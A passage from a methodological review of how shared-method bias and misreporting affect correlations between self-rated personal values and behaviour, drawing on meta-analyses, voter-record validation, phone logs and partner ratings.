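Philip Podsakoff, a management researcher, and various co-authors have argued for two decades that the bias is common and damaging. In their 2003 review, they reported that one variable accounted for about 35 per cent of the variance in another when the two shared a method, and about 11 per cent when researchers had controlled for this. These figures correspond to correlations of roughly .59 and .33.

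For their 2024 review, Podsakoff and colleagues collected 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. They compared correlations where one person rated both variables with correlations where the ratings came from different sources. When both variables were favourable, such as conscientiousness and job performance, the single-source correlation was on average 1.65 times as large as the different-source one. The ratio varied from 1.09 at the 20th percentile to 2.18 at the 80th.

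They call this ratio an inflation rate, but that name is overstated, because the ratio treats the correlation from separate sources as the true one, and noise has lowered that correlation too. In the illustrative model with method loadings of .45, the ratio is .39 to .19, or about 2, but .39 is only 1.3 times the true correlation. With method loadings of .22, the ratio is 1.25, which looks like inflation even though the questionnaire correlation of .24 is below the true one. Paul Spector, an organisational psychologist at the University of South Florida and a member of the 2010 panel, makes a similar point about ratings by colleagues and supervisors. If these ratings give a different result from self-reports, the researcher doesn't know whether the self-reports were biased or the other people were inaccurate.

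The measures in these comparisons may also have method variance that they do not share. James Conway, another member of the panel, notes that such variance lowers the correlation between two measures, and he suspects that the literature contains underestimates for this reason. The reading on Maria's meter, for example, depends on the size of her flat.

### The case that it is overstated

*Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006), by Spector, argues against the belief that two measures correlate too highly simply because both are self-reports. If the method produced correlations, he argues, all the self-reports in a study would be correlated, and often they are not. On the panel, he wanted to retire the term "method variance" because researchers cannot control for something that doesn't exist.

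His evidence applies less readily to values research. Centred value scores, weighted by the number of items for each value, add up to zero for every respondent. Their weighted covariances with any behaviour must therefore also add up to zero, so some must be negative unless all of them are zero. This means that finding values with no correlation, or a negative one, with a behaviour is not evidence that the shared method is harmless.

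Despite the phrase "urban legend", Spector also accepts that biases exist. He holds that they arise from particular combinations of a method and a topic, and gives self-presentation on sensitive subjects as an example. Self-reports of values and of the acts that express them could plausibly be biased in this way, because people like to look good on both. On this point, he and Podsakoff disagree more about terminology than about the facts.

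Lance and colleagues accept that shared method variance raises correlations, but they found that measurement error "almost completely offset" the increase. For example, in an earlier study by Lance and Sloan of life satisfaction ratings, the observed correlations averaged .30, and the average was .29 after correction for shared method variance and measurement error. Lance said that the match might be a coincidence and that nobody knew how widespread such offsetting was.

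In this model, with the shares that Lance and colleagues estimated, noise and method bias cancel exactly at a true correlation of .30, but a true correlation of .10 would come out as .22 and one of .50 as .38. Noise offsets the bias by shrinking the real correlation, so if a value is unrelated to a behaviour, the whole method effect remains. Self-reports would therefore make weak and strong relations look more alike than they are, which matters when comparing how well different values predict behaviour.

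Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, go further than Lance. They cite a simulation by Fuller and colleagues in which, at typical reliabilities, inflation appeared only when method variance exceeded 60 per cent of the total. That figure can't come from the simple model above, where the method share at which the errors cancel can never exceed the true correlation. If the true correlation is .30, any method share above 30 per cent inflates the result. The simulation must define method variance differently or spread it across the items in another way, so its threshold is not a sound basis for ruling out inflation in a study that correlates one value score with one behaviour score. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, in *The biasing effect of common method variance* (2021), used algebra instead of simulated data and rejected the view that the bias matters more in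 theory than in practice.

Some results from values research suggest a smaller addition than the published averages. In the Polish study by Skimina and colleagues, valuing nature correlated only .10 with picking up litter, although people have reason to look good on both. If a shared method had added .18, the correlation would have been negative without it, which is hard to believe. However, that study used centred scores, a two-week gap and acts that had not been chosen to express values, all of which guard against a shared-method effect. An addition of .20 would not be surprising in a study with raw scores, one sitting and acts worded like the value portraits.

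### When behaviour shapes the value rating

Maria may match her reported behaviour to her value ratings because she wants to be consistent, but her behaviour can also influence how she rates her values. The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an outsider would, especially when their feelings on the subject are weak or unclear.

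Whether this counts as bias depends on how long the inference lasts. If years of cycling to work have convinced Maria that nature matters to her, the correlation is real and would also show up in a record of her journeys. The only mistake would be to say that the value caused the cycling. But a list of 85 acts may also prompt an inference on the spot. If Maria gives the nature portrait a 6 just after ticking a row of green habits, but would give it a 5 again a week later, the extra point is an artefact of the questionnaire.

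Researchers can test for this effect by varying the order of the questions. In a footnote to a 2017 article, Schwartz and colleagues report a small pilot in which 15 people answered the values questions first and another 15 answered the behaviour questions first. Correlations were higher when the behaviour questions came first. Self-perception theory predicts this difference, but it would also appear if people wanted to seem consistent with the acts they had just reported.

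With only 15 people in each group, the pilot is far too small to settle whether order matters, because chance alone could easily produce a correlation of .20 in one group and .60 in the other. Reliably detecting a difference between correlations of .30 and .40 would require about 1,200 people in each order. Large online surveys reach such numbers, and assigning the order at random takes almost no effort, so there is little excuse for not running that study. Until somebody does, asking about values first seems the safer choice, though it leaves people free to adjust their reports of behaviour to fit the values they have just reported.

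### Remedies in the design of the study

The most effective remedy is to measure the behaviour through another source, such as a record or another person's rating. When this isn't possible, a researcher can put time between the two questionnaires. Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) found that correlations between two favourable variables were 1.21 times as large when people answered at one time as when they answered at two. By that ratio, a correlation of .30 from one sitting would be about .25 with a gap. The ratio for one source compared with two was 1.65, which would reduce the correlation to about .18.

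The gap has to be long enough, since the studies they cite found an appreciable drop after three weeks to a month and none after an hour. It also can't be too long, because people change. Roccas and Sagiv report that value scores correlated between .67 and .94 with the same scores a month later, and between .50 and .66 after two years. The lower correlations after two years may reflect real change in people's values. A month looks like a sensible compromise for values research, but no gap removes the effect of a lasting self-image or a lasting habit in using the scale.

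A distraction task is easier to arrange than a two-week gap or a different source. Rubenstein and colleagues interrupted a survey with a task meant to take people's minds off their earlier answers, and checked whether this lowered correlations as much as either of those would. Of 39 pairs of variables, a 5-minute task did so for none, a 7.5-minute task for 20, and a 10-minute task for only 12. There is no obvious reason for a longer task to work less well, which suggests that chance played a part. The task worked for all four pairs of attitudes and for none of the six pairs of personality traits. The study did not include values, but if they behave like traits, the task would be of little use.

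Using different response formats is worthwhile but won't change much. In one body of research, correlations were 39 per cent larger when both questionnaires had the same number of answer points, but there was no such effect when they used the same type of scale. Values studies already tend to use different scales, one for similarity and one for frequency. Placing unrelated questions between similar items should also help, but it makes the questionnaire longer and more tiring.

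Podsakoff and colleagues cite work by Lelkes and colleagues in which anonymous respondents admitted to more undesirable behaviour but may also have answered less carefully, a drawback of anonymity that researchers often overlook. If so, anonymity reduces self-presentation but increases random error, and both changes can lower the correlation.

### Remedies in the statistics

A marker variable is a scale that should have nothing to do with either values or the behaviour but looks like the other questionnaires. If it correlates with them anyway, the researcher puts this down to method and removes it:

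adjusted r = (observed r − marker r) / (1 − marker r)

With an observed correlation of .39 and a marker correlation of .10, the adjusted correlation is .32. The formula assumes that the method affects every measure equally, so it misses the effects of people's wish to be consistent and their beliefs about which values and acts go together. These link particular values to particular acts and should not affect an unrelated marker. An unrelated marker is also hard to find in this field, because Schwartz's theory links values to so much of what people think and do. Some researchers use the smallest correlation in the study as the marker correlation, which makes no sense with centred scores, because centring forces some correlations to be zero or negative.

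Another approach is to add a method factor, a hypothetical variable that influences every questionnaire item, to the statistical model. If the researcher has not measured what the factor stands for, it may absorb real relations as well as bias. In a simulation by Richardson and colleagues, this technique was right only 41 per cent of the time about whether method variance was present.

Podsakoff and colleagues prefer a method factor based on a measured source of bias, such as a self-presentation scale. This factor removes only the bias that researchers have measured, and it can also remove too much, because, as Conway warns, a supposed nuisance may be part of what a researcher wants to study. Plausibly, people who value conformity or face do care more about approval, so a model that removes the wish for approval may also remove some of the value.

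Harman's single-factor test is the most widely used check and also the weakest. The researcher enters all the items into a factor analysis, which looks for common dimensions behind the answers. If the first dimension accounts for less than half of the variance, researchers usually conclude that method bias is not a problem. Bozionelos and Simmering reviewed 1,710 studies in human resource management and were reassured that such checks after data collection seldom found bias. Podsakoff and colleagues reply that these techniques are too poor for a finding of no bias to mean much, and they want researchers to stop using Harman's test.

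They are right about the test. Suppose ten measures have no real relation to each other but all correlate .20 because they share a method. The first dimension then accounts for about 28 per cent of the variance. That is well under half, so the study passes, even though the shared method produced every correlation in it.

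## Checking reports of behaviour against records of the same behaviour

A researcher can compare each person's report with a record when a meter, a phone log or an electoral register covers the same act as the questionnaire. For a study of values, it matters how large the differences between report and record are, and whether they are related to what people value.

### Three sources of error

The most ordinary reason for a report to differ from the record is recall error. Maria doesn't remember how often she left the heating on last winter, so her estimate may be too high or too low. She may also remember perfectly well but give a better answer to impress whoever reads it, which psychologists call impression management. Or she may sincerely believe that she is more careful than she is, which is self-deception. Both are forms of self-presentation. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are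 social desirability scales desirable?*, describe impression management as deliberate and aimed at other people, and self-deception as unconscious and aimed at keeping a good image of oneself.

These errors should affect reports differently. Forgetting should lead people to overreport some acts and underreport others. Impression management should make them overreport admired acts, especially when they can be identified. Self-deception should do the same, but a promise of anonymity won't reduce it, because Maria doesn't think she has anything to hide. In practice, recall error and self-deception overlap when people fill gaps in memory from their self-image.

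### Environmental behaviour and screen time

In 2014, Kormos and Gifford published the main meta-analysis of environmental behaviour. According to *The Validity of Self-Report Measures of Pro-Environmental Behavior*, a summary by the North American Association for Environmental Education, they found 15 studies that had both a self-report and an "objective" measure of the same behaviour for the same person or household. The studies covered 19 behaviours and 6,260 individuals or households. On average, self-reports correlated .46 with the objective measure. By Funder and Ozer's conversion, this means that 73 in 100 people who report a lot of a behaviour also score high on the objective measure.

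The average conceals large differences between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Number of behaviours studied | Correlation between report and objective measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing forest | 1 | .73 |
| Using electricity, gas or oil | 5 | .61 |
| Several behaviours combined | 3 | .55 |
| Food consumption | 1 | .31 |
| Transport | 1 | .30 |
| Using water | 2 | .29 |
| Recycling and reusing materials | 6 | .28 |

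Forest clearing and recycling may be at opposite ends of the table because clearing a piece of forest is a large, memorable act, while recycling consists of hundreds of small ones. But this explanation doesn't fit energy, which people also use in many small amounts, and several rows of the table are based on a single behaviour.

In two of the 15 studies, the "objective" measures included ratings by spouses, housemates or other people close to the participant, which are informant reports. Nine studies used trained observers, whose presence may change what people do, and eight used meters. The correlation did not differ significantly by type of measure, but 15 studies are too few to rule out a difference.

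The correlation of .46 between reported and recorded behaviour leaves 79 per cent of the variance unexplained, as NAAEE stresses. False reports do not account for all of this. Maria's report and the household meter can disagree even if both are accurate, because the meter includes her son's gaming computer. The correlation is therefore a rough lower limit on how well people report their own behaviour.

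Phone logs are a closer match to self-reports, because they usually cover one person and the activity the question asks about. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of 66 correlations between people's estimates of their media use and logs of that use, drawn from 44 studies, and found an average of .38. They found no evidence that it mattered whether people estimated time or number of uses. Questionnaires about problematic use, such as feeling addicted to one's phone, correlated only .25 with the logs.

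The average estimate was also rarely accurate, falling within 5 per cent of the logged mean in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23. This even split suggests recall error more than self-presentation, which should have pushed most of the reports in the same direction. Parry and colleagues explain that people find frequent behaviour hard to recall when it is mixed in with their other activities, and phone use often consists of very brief checks during other tasks. Some logs are also inaccurate because they count an app running in the background as use.

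### When over-reporting changes a correlation

In one study in that meta-analysis, 45 participants reported an average of 73 minutes of use, while the log recorded an average of 4. Their reports still correlated .87 with the log, the most extreme result in the set. Participants greatly overstated their use, but those who used the medium more also tended to report more.

If everybody adds two hours to their true phone time, or everybody doubles it, the standard scores stay the same, and so does the correlation with values. Reports with errors like these would be badly misleading about how many minutes people spend on their phones, but nearly as useful as accurate ones for testing whether hedonistic people spend more.

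What matters is how the error varies between people. Suppose each report is the true behaviour plus an error, and the error is unrelated to the behaviour itself. Then

reported r = (true r + k × e) / √(1 + k²)

where k is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the behaviour, and e is the correlation between the error and the value.

Suppose the true correlation between valuing nature and saving energy is .15, and the error in the reports varies as much as the behaviour, so that k is 1. The reports then have twice the variance of the behaviour, and their standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, times as large. If the error is unrelated to the value, the correlation falls to .15 / 1.41, or .11. If people who value nature also tend to overstate their savings, with a correlation of .30 between value and error, the reported correlation is (.15 + .30) / 1.41, or .32, which is more than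 twice the true one.

In this example, reports correlate .71 with the behaviour, much higher than the meta-analyses found. The next table repeats the calculation using the level of agreement from the meta-analyses and treating the record as a perfect measure. The true correlation is .15 throughout.

| Correlation between report and record | Error unrelated to the value | Error correlates .10 with the value | Error correlates .30 with the value |
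|---|---|---|---|
| .71 | .11 | .18 | .32 |
| .46, as for environmental behaviour | .07 | .16 | .34 |
| .38, as for media use | .06 | .15 | .33 |

When reports are this inaccurate, the correlation between a value and reported behaviour depends more on who misreports than on who performs the acts. With agreement of .38 between reports and records, a correlation of only .10 between the value and the reporting error is enough to cancel the whole effect of the noise. The resulting correlation of .15 is therefore not evidence that the reports were accurate.

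### Claimed votes and the electoral register

Voting is the best behaviour to examine for such related errors. It happens on a known date, many people regard it as a duty, and American registers record who voted, though not for whom. Surveys nearly everywhere overestimate turnout. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* cites a meta-analysis by Selb and Munzert in which reported turnout exceeded official turnout by an average of 13 percentage points across 130 studies in 43 countries.

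Part of that gap could arise because voters are more willing to answer surveys about politics. A researcher has to look people up individually to separate this effect from false answers. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, had a commercial data firm match the respondents of a large online survey to the voter files of the American states after the 2008 presidential election. Among 26,181 people, 84.3 per cent said they had voted, and 68.5 per cent had a record of voting. Almost everyone with a record said they had voted. Of those without one, 52 per cent also said so, compared with 25 to 28 per cent in the face-to-face election studies of the 1980s.

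Forgetting doesn't explain false reports of voting well. The survey company carried out 98 per cent of the interviews within two weeks of the election, and forgetful people should sometimes have failed to report a vote they had cast. The same respondents were accurate about matters that carry less prestige. About 94 per cent of people listed as Democrats, Republicans, black or white gave answers that matched the file, whereas 64 per cent of those who weren't registered to vote said they were. However, people who vote in most elections may assume that they voted in this one too, and this kind of recall error would produce only false reports of voting.

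Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2016), in *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys*, think the records are at fault. When a computer fails to match a voter to her entry in the file, her true report of voting looks like a nonvoter's lie. They also found that the answers they could check were extremely accurate, which they would not expect if lying were the main problem.

In *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, Enamorado and Imai (2020) linked two surveys on the 2016 election to a voter file of more than 180 million records, using open-source software that estimates how likely each match is to be correct. Among people they found in the file with no vote recorded, over 30 per cent in one survey and over 40 per cent in the other said they had voted. Failed matches can't explain these false reports, since the researchers had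 found these people in the file.

They attribute the high accuracy in the opposing study to its combining voters and nonvoters, and the arithmetic supports them. In the smaller of their two surveys, the stricter matching left 2,258 voters, of whom 98.5 per cent reported correctly, and 290 nonvoters, of whom 30.8 per cent falsely claimed to have voted. About 95 per cent of the whole group therefore reported correctly, even though nearly a third of the nonvoters did not. Poor records contribute to the gap, and Mississippi's were especially bad in 2008, but Ansolabehere and Hersh found that the same kinds of people over-reported in the counties with the best records.

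### Who makes the false claims

People who falsely claimed to have voted resembled voters. In 2008, nonvoters were about 15 percentage points more likely to make a false claim for each step up the scale of interest in public affairs, with education, income, age and other characteristics held constant. Strong partisans, the well educated and regular churchgoers also over-reported more. Enamorado and Imai found much the same for 2016.

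As the worked example predicts, false claims of voting made the link between education and voting look stronger. Reported voters were 22 percentage points more likely than reported nonvoters to have a university degree, but the difference by the record was only 10 points. The difference more than doubled because educated nonvoters were more likely to claim falsely that they had voted. If the same number of nonvoters had made false claims regardless of education, mixing them in with the real voters would have reduced the difference to about 8 points. The correlation between having a degree and voting is inflated somewhat less. From these figures, it is about 1.7 times as large by report as by record.

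A model using all the personal characteristics explained nearly twice as much of the variance in reported voting as in recorded voting. Ansolabehere and Hersh conclude that such models partly identify people who think of themselves as voters. This matters for research on values because interest in politics, rather like a value, gives people a reason both to vote and to say that they did.

Still, these analyses did not include Schwartz's values, and voting is an unusually public duty. Parry and colleagues cite a study of phone use in which how inaccurately people reported their use was related to their well-being, so reporting errors can correlate with the predictor even when the behaviour isn't especially admirable. There is less direct evidence for environmental behaviour. Kormos and Gifford found that women tended to over-report and that studies with more men showed closer agreement between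 reported and observed behaviour, but this does not show that people who value nature exaggerate.

To test whether values influence reports, a researcher could take people with the same home energy meter reading and see whether those who value nature more also report saving more energy. This works only if the meter covers the behaviour people are reporting. If Maria saves energy mainly at the office, her home meter doesn't record it, and her higher report may be correct.

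### Do people who want to look good report greener lives?

Environmental psychologists have mostly used an easier test. They give people a social desirability scale, a questionnaire that lists admirable but uncommon behaviours, such as never gossiping. People who claim many of these behaviours are presumably exaggerating, and may also exaggerate how much they recycle.

Vesely and Klöckner (2020), in *Social Desirability in Environmental Psychology Research*, pooled results from 29 papers in three meta-analyses. Scores on social desirability scales correlated .11 with self-reported environmental behaviour, .08 with intentions and .06 with attitudes, a broad category that included values concerning nature. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised these correlations only to .13, .09 and .08.

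With correlations as low as these, a general wish to look good can inflate the relation between values and behaviour only slightly. In Lance's model, such a wish adds the product of its correlations with the two measures, and .11 × .06 is less than .01. But the studies varied widely, with correlations for behaviour ranging from −.20 to .37. In Oerke and Bogner's study, the scale correlated .33 with behaviour and .20 with attitudes, which would add about .07.

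However, a general scale could miss the error that matters here. Vesely and Klöckner raise the possibility that people with green convictions overstate their green behaviour while people who dislike environmentalism understate theirs. Suppose half the respondents value nature and report one act a week too many, while the other half don't value it and report one too few. The average report is then correct. A general wish to look good goes with higher reports in one half and lower reports in the other, so it shows no correlation overall. But the error correlates perfectly with the value, which raises the correlation between the value and reported behaviour. The small figures are therefore good evidence against a uniform tendency to look virtuous, but weak evidence against people exaggerating in the direction of their own values.

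### Exaggeration or real good conduct?

Psychologists have also long disputed what these scales measure. If Tom says he never gossips, he may be faking ("style") or he may actually be discreet ("substance"). If the scales measure substance, a researcher who controls for them removes real differences between people, which is the risk Conway warned about.

In *Social desirability scales*, McCrae and Costa (1983) compared the self-reports of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses and concluded that social desirability scales measure real traits more than response style. In *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, Uziel (2010) also judged the scales unsatisfactory as measures of response style. He interpreted a high impression management score as a sign of self-control in dealing with other people.

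In the newest study, *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, Perinelli (2026) followed 2,648 Dutch adults through six yearly surveys. Their scores on a ten-item scale kept much the same rank order from year to year, as personality traits do, and were related to personality. Changes in the scores were also related to job satisfaction. Perinelli concludes that the scores behave like a trait. But a lasting habit of exaggerating would be just as stable, and because people also rated their own personality and job satisfaction, the same habit could have produced those relations.

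*Substance and style in socially desirable responding* provides evidence for both readings. Two small groups of Finnish army officer trainees answered as applicants and again three years later. They generally scored higher as applicants, when they had a reason to impress, but to a considerable extent the same people scored high both times.

Lanz and colleagues compared scores on social desirability scales with behaviour rather than with anyone's description of it. They collected 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people, who had completed such a scale and played an economic game, such as deciding how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. They argued that high scorers should share more if the scales measure real goodness, and less if the scales measure faking. The average correlation between scale scores and sharing, corrected for the unreliability of the scales, was .04. They conclude that the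 scales measure neither clearly, and advise researchers to stop using them.

Their prediction for faking seems too strong. Both generous and selfish people can exaggerate, and if they do so equally, a pure measure of exaggeration would have zero correlation with sharing, which is close to what the study found. The result is therefore stronger evidence against substance than against style. However, a single choice in a game is a noisy measure of generosity, and the correction did not allow for that.

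Lanz and colleagues also describe a study by Müller and Moshagen that comes closer to a decisive test, because the same people made both a hypothetical and a real decision about sharing money. People with higher impression management scores showed a larger gap between what they said they would give and what they gave, as the style reading predicts. But they also cheated less in a task that allowed it, which fits the substance reading.

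Vesely and Klöckner recommend including social desirability scales as control variables, while Lanz and colleagues advise against it. Because the scales are only weakly related to answers to environmental questions, including them will usually change the results very little. A researcher who adds a scale and sees no change may conclude too readily that self-presentation has not affected her study. That conclusion would be better supported if the scale predicted the difference between reported and recorded behaviour.

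### Anonymity, indirect questions and warnings

Researchers usually promise anonymity as a precaution, but this can reduce only impression management. Lanz and colleagues cite research in which people admitted to more sensitive behaviour on a computer than on paper. But in one of the 2016 surveys that Enamorado and Imai checked, reported turnout exceeded recorded turnout by 15 points among people who spoke to an interviewer and by 17 points among those who answered online. Embarrassment in front of an interviewer evidently isn't the main cause of false claims of voting. However, the online respondents weren't anonymous either, because the survey organisation had names for nearly all of them.

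Indirect questioning protects people from having to defend their own habits by asking about other people's. A researcher may ask respondents how often their neighbours recycle, on the theory that the answers will reveal the respondents' own habits. Vesely and Klöckner point out that the answers may simply describe what respondents think their neighbours do. A study of values would then be using beliefs about neighbours as its outcome measure instead of the respondents' own behaviour.

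Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, asks respondents about their own behaviour but hides what each answer means. In one version, the respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 75 per cent of people say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points, and the other 25 come from the half who answered truthfully, so half of them did the act. The method gives a good estimate for the group but adds noise to each person's answer. With these numbers, a true correlation of .15 falls to .09. The researcher can correct for this because she knows the coin's probabilities, but she needs about three times as many respondents for the same precision. The method doesn't correct for self-deception, because a respondent who wrongly believes she recycles will still say so when the coin lands tails.

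Researchers can also reduce over-reporting by changing the question, which is cheaper than checking records. Ansolabehere and Hersh cite an experiment in which offering people acceptable excuses for not voting reduced over-reporting by eight percentage points. A question about energy use might similarly mention that many people have little control over their heating. Such wording makes an unflattering answer easier to give, though it may also lead some people to use an excuse they don't need.

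Warning respondents about checks is one of the most directly supported ways to reduce false reports. When Hanmer, Banks and White told people in a nationally representative survey that their answers would be checked against public records, over-reporting of voting fell and the answers became more accurate. At least some false claims must therefore have been deliberate or careless, since a warning can't help people remember what they have forgotten.

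Warning respondents that their reports will be checked has limited use, because an honest warning requires records, and a researcher who has records for everybody may as well use them as the outcome measure. Warnings make more sense when records are expensive. She could tell all respondents that she will check a random tenth of them, obtain the meter readings for that tenth, and use those cases to estimate whether the remaining errors are related to the value.

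## Asking partners and peers to rate the behaviour

Meters and registers do not record most of the behaviour that interests values researchers, such as keeping a promise or giving way in an argument. People close to the respondent may have seen this behaviour, so a researcher can ask them for informant reports of it while the respondent rates her own values.

The main advantage of asking partners and peers is that the two scores come from different people, so Maria's wish to be consistent and her habit of agreeing with statements no longer affect both. In Lance's model, the two methods are still related, but the relation should be weak when it is between the answering habits of two different people.

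Partner ratings have other problems. Maria's partner is also filling in a questionnaire, he has to remember a year of someone else's life, and he is probably fond of her, which could bias his answers. He also can't directly observe some of the behaviours in the Everyday Behavior Questionnaire, such as whether Maria avoids walking alone on a dark street, because she isn't alone when he is with her.

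When he doesn't know, he will probably guess from what he thinks Maria cares about. Some of that impression comes from Maria, who may have told him many times how much nature matters to her. Her self-presentation can therefore still affect his rating, and he may credit her with green habits he has never seen.

### Which values held up best

The first systematic comparison came from Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior: Strength and Structure of Relations*. In three studies of common, recurrent behaviour, they drew on ratings by the respondents themselves, by their partners and by their peers. They wanted to know whether all ten values relate to everyday behaviour and which ones relate to it most strongly. The values fell into three groups:

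| Relation to the behaviours that express the value | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

In his chapter for Roccas and Sagiv, Fischer reports a second result from the same work. Values correlated consistently more weakly with observers' ratings of behaviour than with self-ratings. He takes this to mean that method bias, faulty memory and self-presentation may have inflated the self-reports. Spector's caution applies here too, since the partners and peers may have been less accurate.

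Benevolence, in the bottom row of the table, was among the values that predicted people's behaviour least well, which is also surprising because people in most countries rank it highest.

### Normative pressure

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms are responsible. If a group expects everybody to keep promises and help their friends, even people who care little about benevolence will do so, and their conduct will be a poor guide to their values. Few groups put similar pressure on their members to seek excitement, so the people who seek it are mostly those who want it. On this account, values motivate behaviour in both cases, but norms partly hide the relation for benevolence.

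An invented example shows how much a norm could weaken the correlation between values and behaviour. Suppose that without any norm, 70 in 100 people who rank benevolence high would visit a sick colleague, and 30 in 100 of those who rank it low. The correlation is .40. Now suppose the whole office expects a visit, and the figures rise to 95 and 85. The correlation falls to .17, although nobody's values have changed, because the norm increases visits more among people who rank benevolence low.

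Fischer's chapter also cites supporting evidence from a meta-analysis that he and Boer published in 2015. It related values to personality traits, which describe how people typically behave, and found stronger correlations where people faced fewer ecological, financial and institutional threats. Several kinds of outside pressure may therefore weaken the link between values and behaviour, though this evidence concerns self-described tendencies rather than particular acts.

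Benevolence may also correlate weakly with behaviour because people barely differ on it. If nearly everybody rates a value highly, little variation is left to correlate with anything. Suppose a value correlates .50 with a behaviour in one population. In another, where the ratings spread only 60 per cent as widely but each point on the scale makes the same difference to behaviour, the correlation would be .33. Researchers can easily check for this by comparing the standard deviations of the values. A narrow spread can't fully explain the results for all four values in the bottom row, because benevolence stands out for its high ratings far more than the others do.

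Norms may also affect how people rate their values. In the closing chapter of the same collection, the psychologist Jan Cieciuch argues that people can consider a value desirable without much desiring it. His example is somebody who is drawn to excitement by temperament but whose parents taught her to believe in tradition and conformity. She sincerely rates tradition and conformity highly, but they conflict with her inclinations and so have less influence on what she does.

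These two accounts predict different patterns. If norms act on behaviour, people who rank benevolence low should often help anyway, whereas if norms act on the ratings, many people who rank it high should seldom help. Self-reports are a poor way to look for the second pattern, because someone who thinks of herself as helpful is unlikely to report that she isn't, though her partner might.

### Pairs in four countries

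The largest study to combine self-ratings and informant ratings is *Value Tradeoffs Propel and Inhibit Behavior* (2017), in which Schwartz and colleagues recruited pairs of people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States. Respondents reported all 19 of their finer-grained values and rated both their own behaviour and the other member's. An earlier Russian study by Schwartz and Butenko used only self-reports, and found that 18 of the 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviour chosen to express them than with any other behaviour. This is impressive support for the theory, but the correlations may partly reflect the same people reporting both their values and their behaviour.

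Self-ratings and other-ratings of the same behaviour correlated .43 on average, ranging from .29 to .61 across behaviours. By Funder and Ozer's conversion, about 72 in 100 people who rate themselves high on a behaviour also get a high rating from their partner, with 64 or 65 at the bottom of the range and about 80 at the top. The average correlation is close to those between reports and objective measures of environmental behaviour (.46) and media use (.38). But two people who live together can agree because they share a mistaken impression, which could not affect an objective measure such as an electricity meter reading.

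Values explained 16 per cent of the variance in behaviour on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about .40 between the behaviour and the best prediction from values. That is high for this field, but for their headline results Schwartz and colleagues averaged each person's self-rating of behaviour with a partner's or peer's rating, so half of the behaviour score still came from the respondent who had rated the values.

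The separate correlations can differ a good deal behind such an average. If self-ratings and other-ratings have equal spread and correlate .43, then

correlation with the averaged rating = (correlation with self-rating + correlation with other-rating) / √(2 × 1.43)

Every row in this table produces the same headline figure:

| Correlation with self-rating | Correlation with other-rating | Correlation with the average of the two |
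|---|---|---|
| .34 | .34 | .40 |
| .40 | .28 | .40 |
| .45 | .23 | .40 |
| .50 | .18 | .40 |

In the first row, the informants fully confirm the self-reports. In the last row, the correlation is almost two thirds lower when somebody else rates the behaviour. Schwartz and colleagues report that self-ratings gave the stronger correlations in most cases, which makes the first row unlikely but doesn't show which of the other rows is right. To learn how values relate to behaviour as another person sees it, readers would need to look for the separate correlations in the online supplement rather than use the 16 per cent.

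Averaging the self- and partner ratings was reasonable because Schwartz and colleagues wanted to test whether behaviour follows the circle of values, and a less noisy score tests this better. Self and partner make partly different mistakes, which cancel to some extent, so the combined correlation in the first row is higher than either of its parts. However, averaging makes the headline results unsuitable for estimating how much a shared source inflates a correlation.

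The abstract reports 1,857 respondents and the tables report 2,016. The difference hardly affects the precision of an average correlation, but anyone including the study in a meta-analysis should find out which figure belongs to which result. They should also allow for the pairing, since responses from two members of a couple are not independent.

### A test across values and a test across people

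If norms weaken the relation between values and behaviour, the relation should be weakest for the values a society considers most important and for the behaviours nearly everybody performs often. Schwartz and colleagues tested both predictions and found that neither the importance of a value nor the frequency of a behaviour consistently changed the strength of the relation.

These results weaken Bardi and Schwartz's explanation but don't refute it. The test compares values with one another, so it has only 19 cases in each country. With so few, the correlation between importance and strength must reach about .46 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the test would often miss a moderate effect of norms. Importance is also a rough measure of pressure. Cieciuch notes that self-direction, like benevolence, ranks near the top in most countries, but people rarely face disapproval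 for failing to think for themselves. A better test would replace importance with respondents' ratings of how strongly others would disapprove if they did not perform each act.

The four-country result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, who compared people on the same value instead of comparing values. For example, Lee and colleagues would ask whether traditional behaviour follows the value of tradition more closely among the devout than among people who care little about tradition. Schwartz and colleagues would ask whether tradition, which most societies rank low, predicts behaviour better than benevolence, which they rank high.

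Experiments can separate norms from values more clearly, because the researcher can vary both. *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values*, by Elster and Ron, reports experiments that induced personal values and social norms and examined their effects on environmental behaviour. Elster and Ron also measured cultural tightness, roughly how strong a society's norms are and how little deviation it tolerates, in one study of 762 people and manipulated it in another of 564. This kind of design allows researchers to study the same behaviour under strong or weak social pressure. Norms are harder to separate from values in a comparison of 19 values, because each value has its own set of acts, and values such as benevolence and stimulation differ in much more than the norms attached to them.

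### How much a like-minded friend could add

Fischer doubts that informants solve the problem of shared method, partly because friends may have similar values. He also mentions halo effects, where a good general impression raises every rating, and the wish to describe a friend in a socially desirable way.

Like any other reporting error, an informant's overly generous ratings raise the correlation only if the generosity is related to the value. This could happen with benevolence, because people who care about others may have fonder friends, who rate them as more helpful than they are.

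Shared values are more troublesome. Suppose Maria's partner also values nature and assumes that she lives as he would like to live himself. This can produce a correlation between her values and his rating even if he has seen nothing. The addition is approximately

similarity of the two people's values × effect of the informant's own values on the rating

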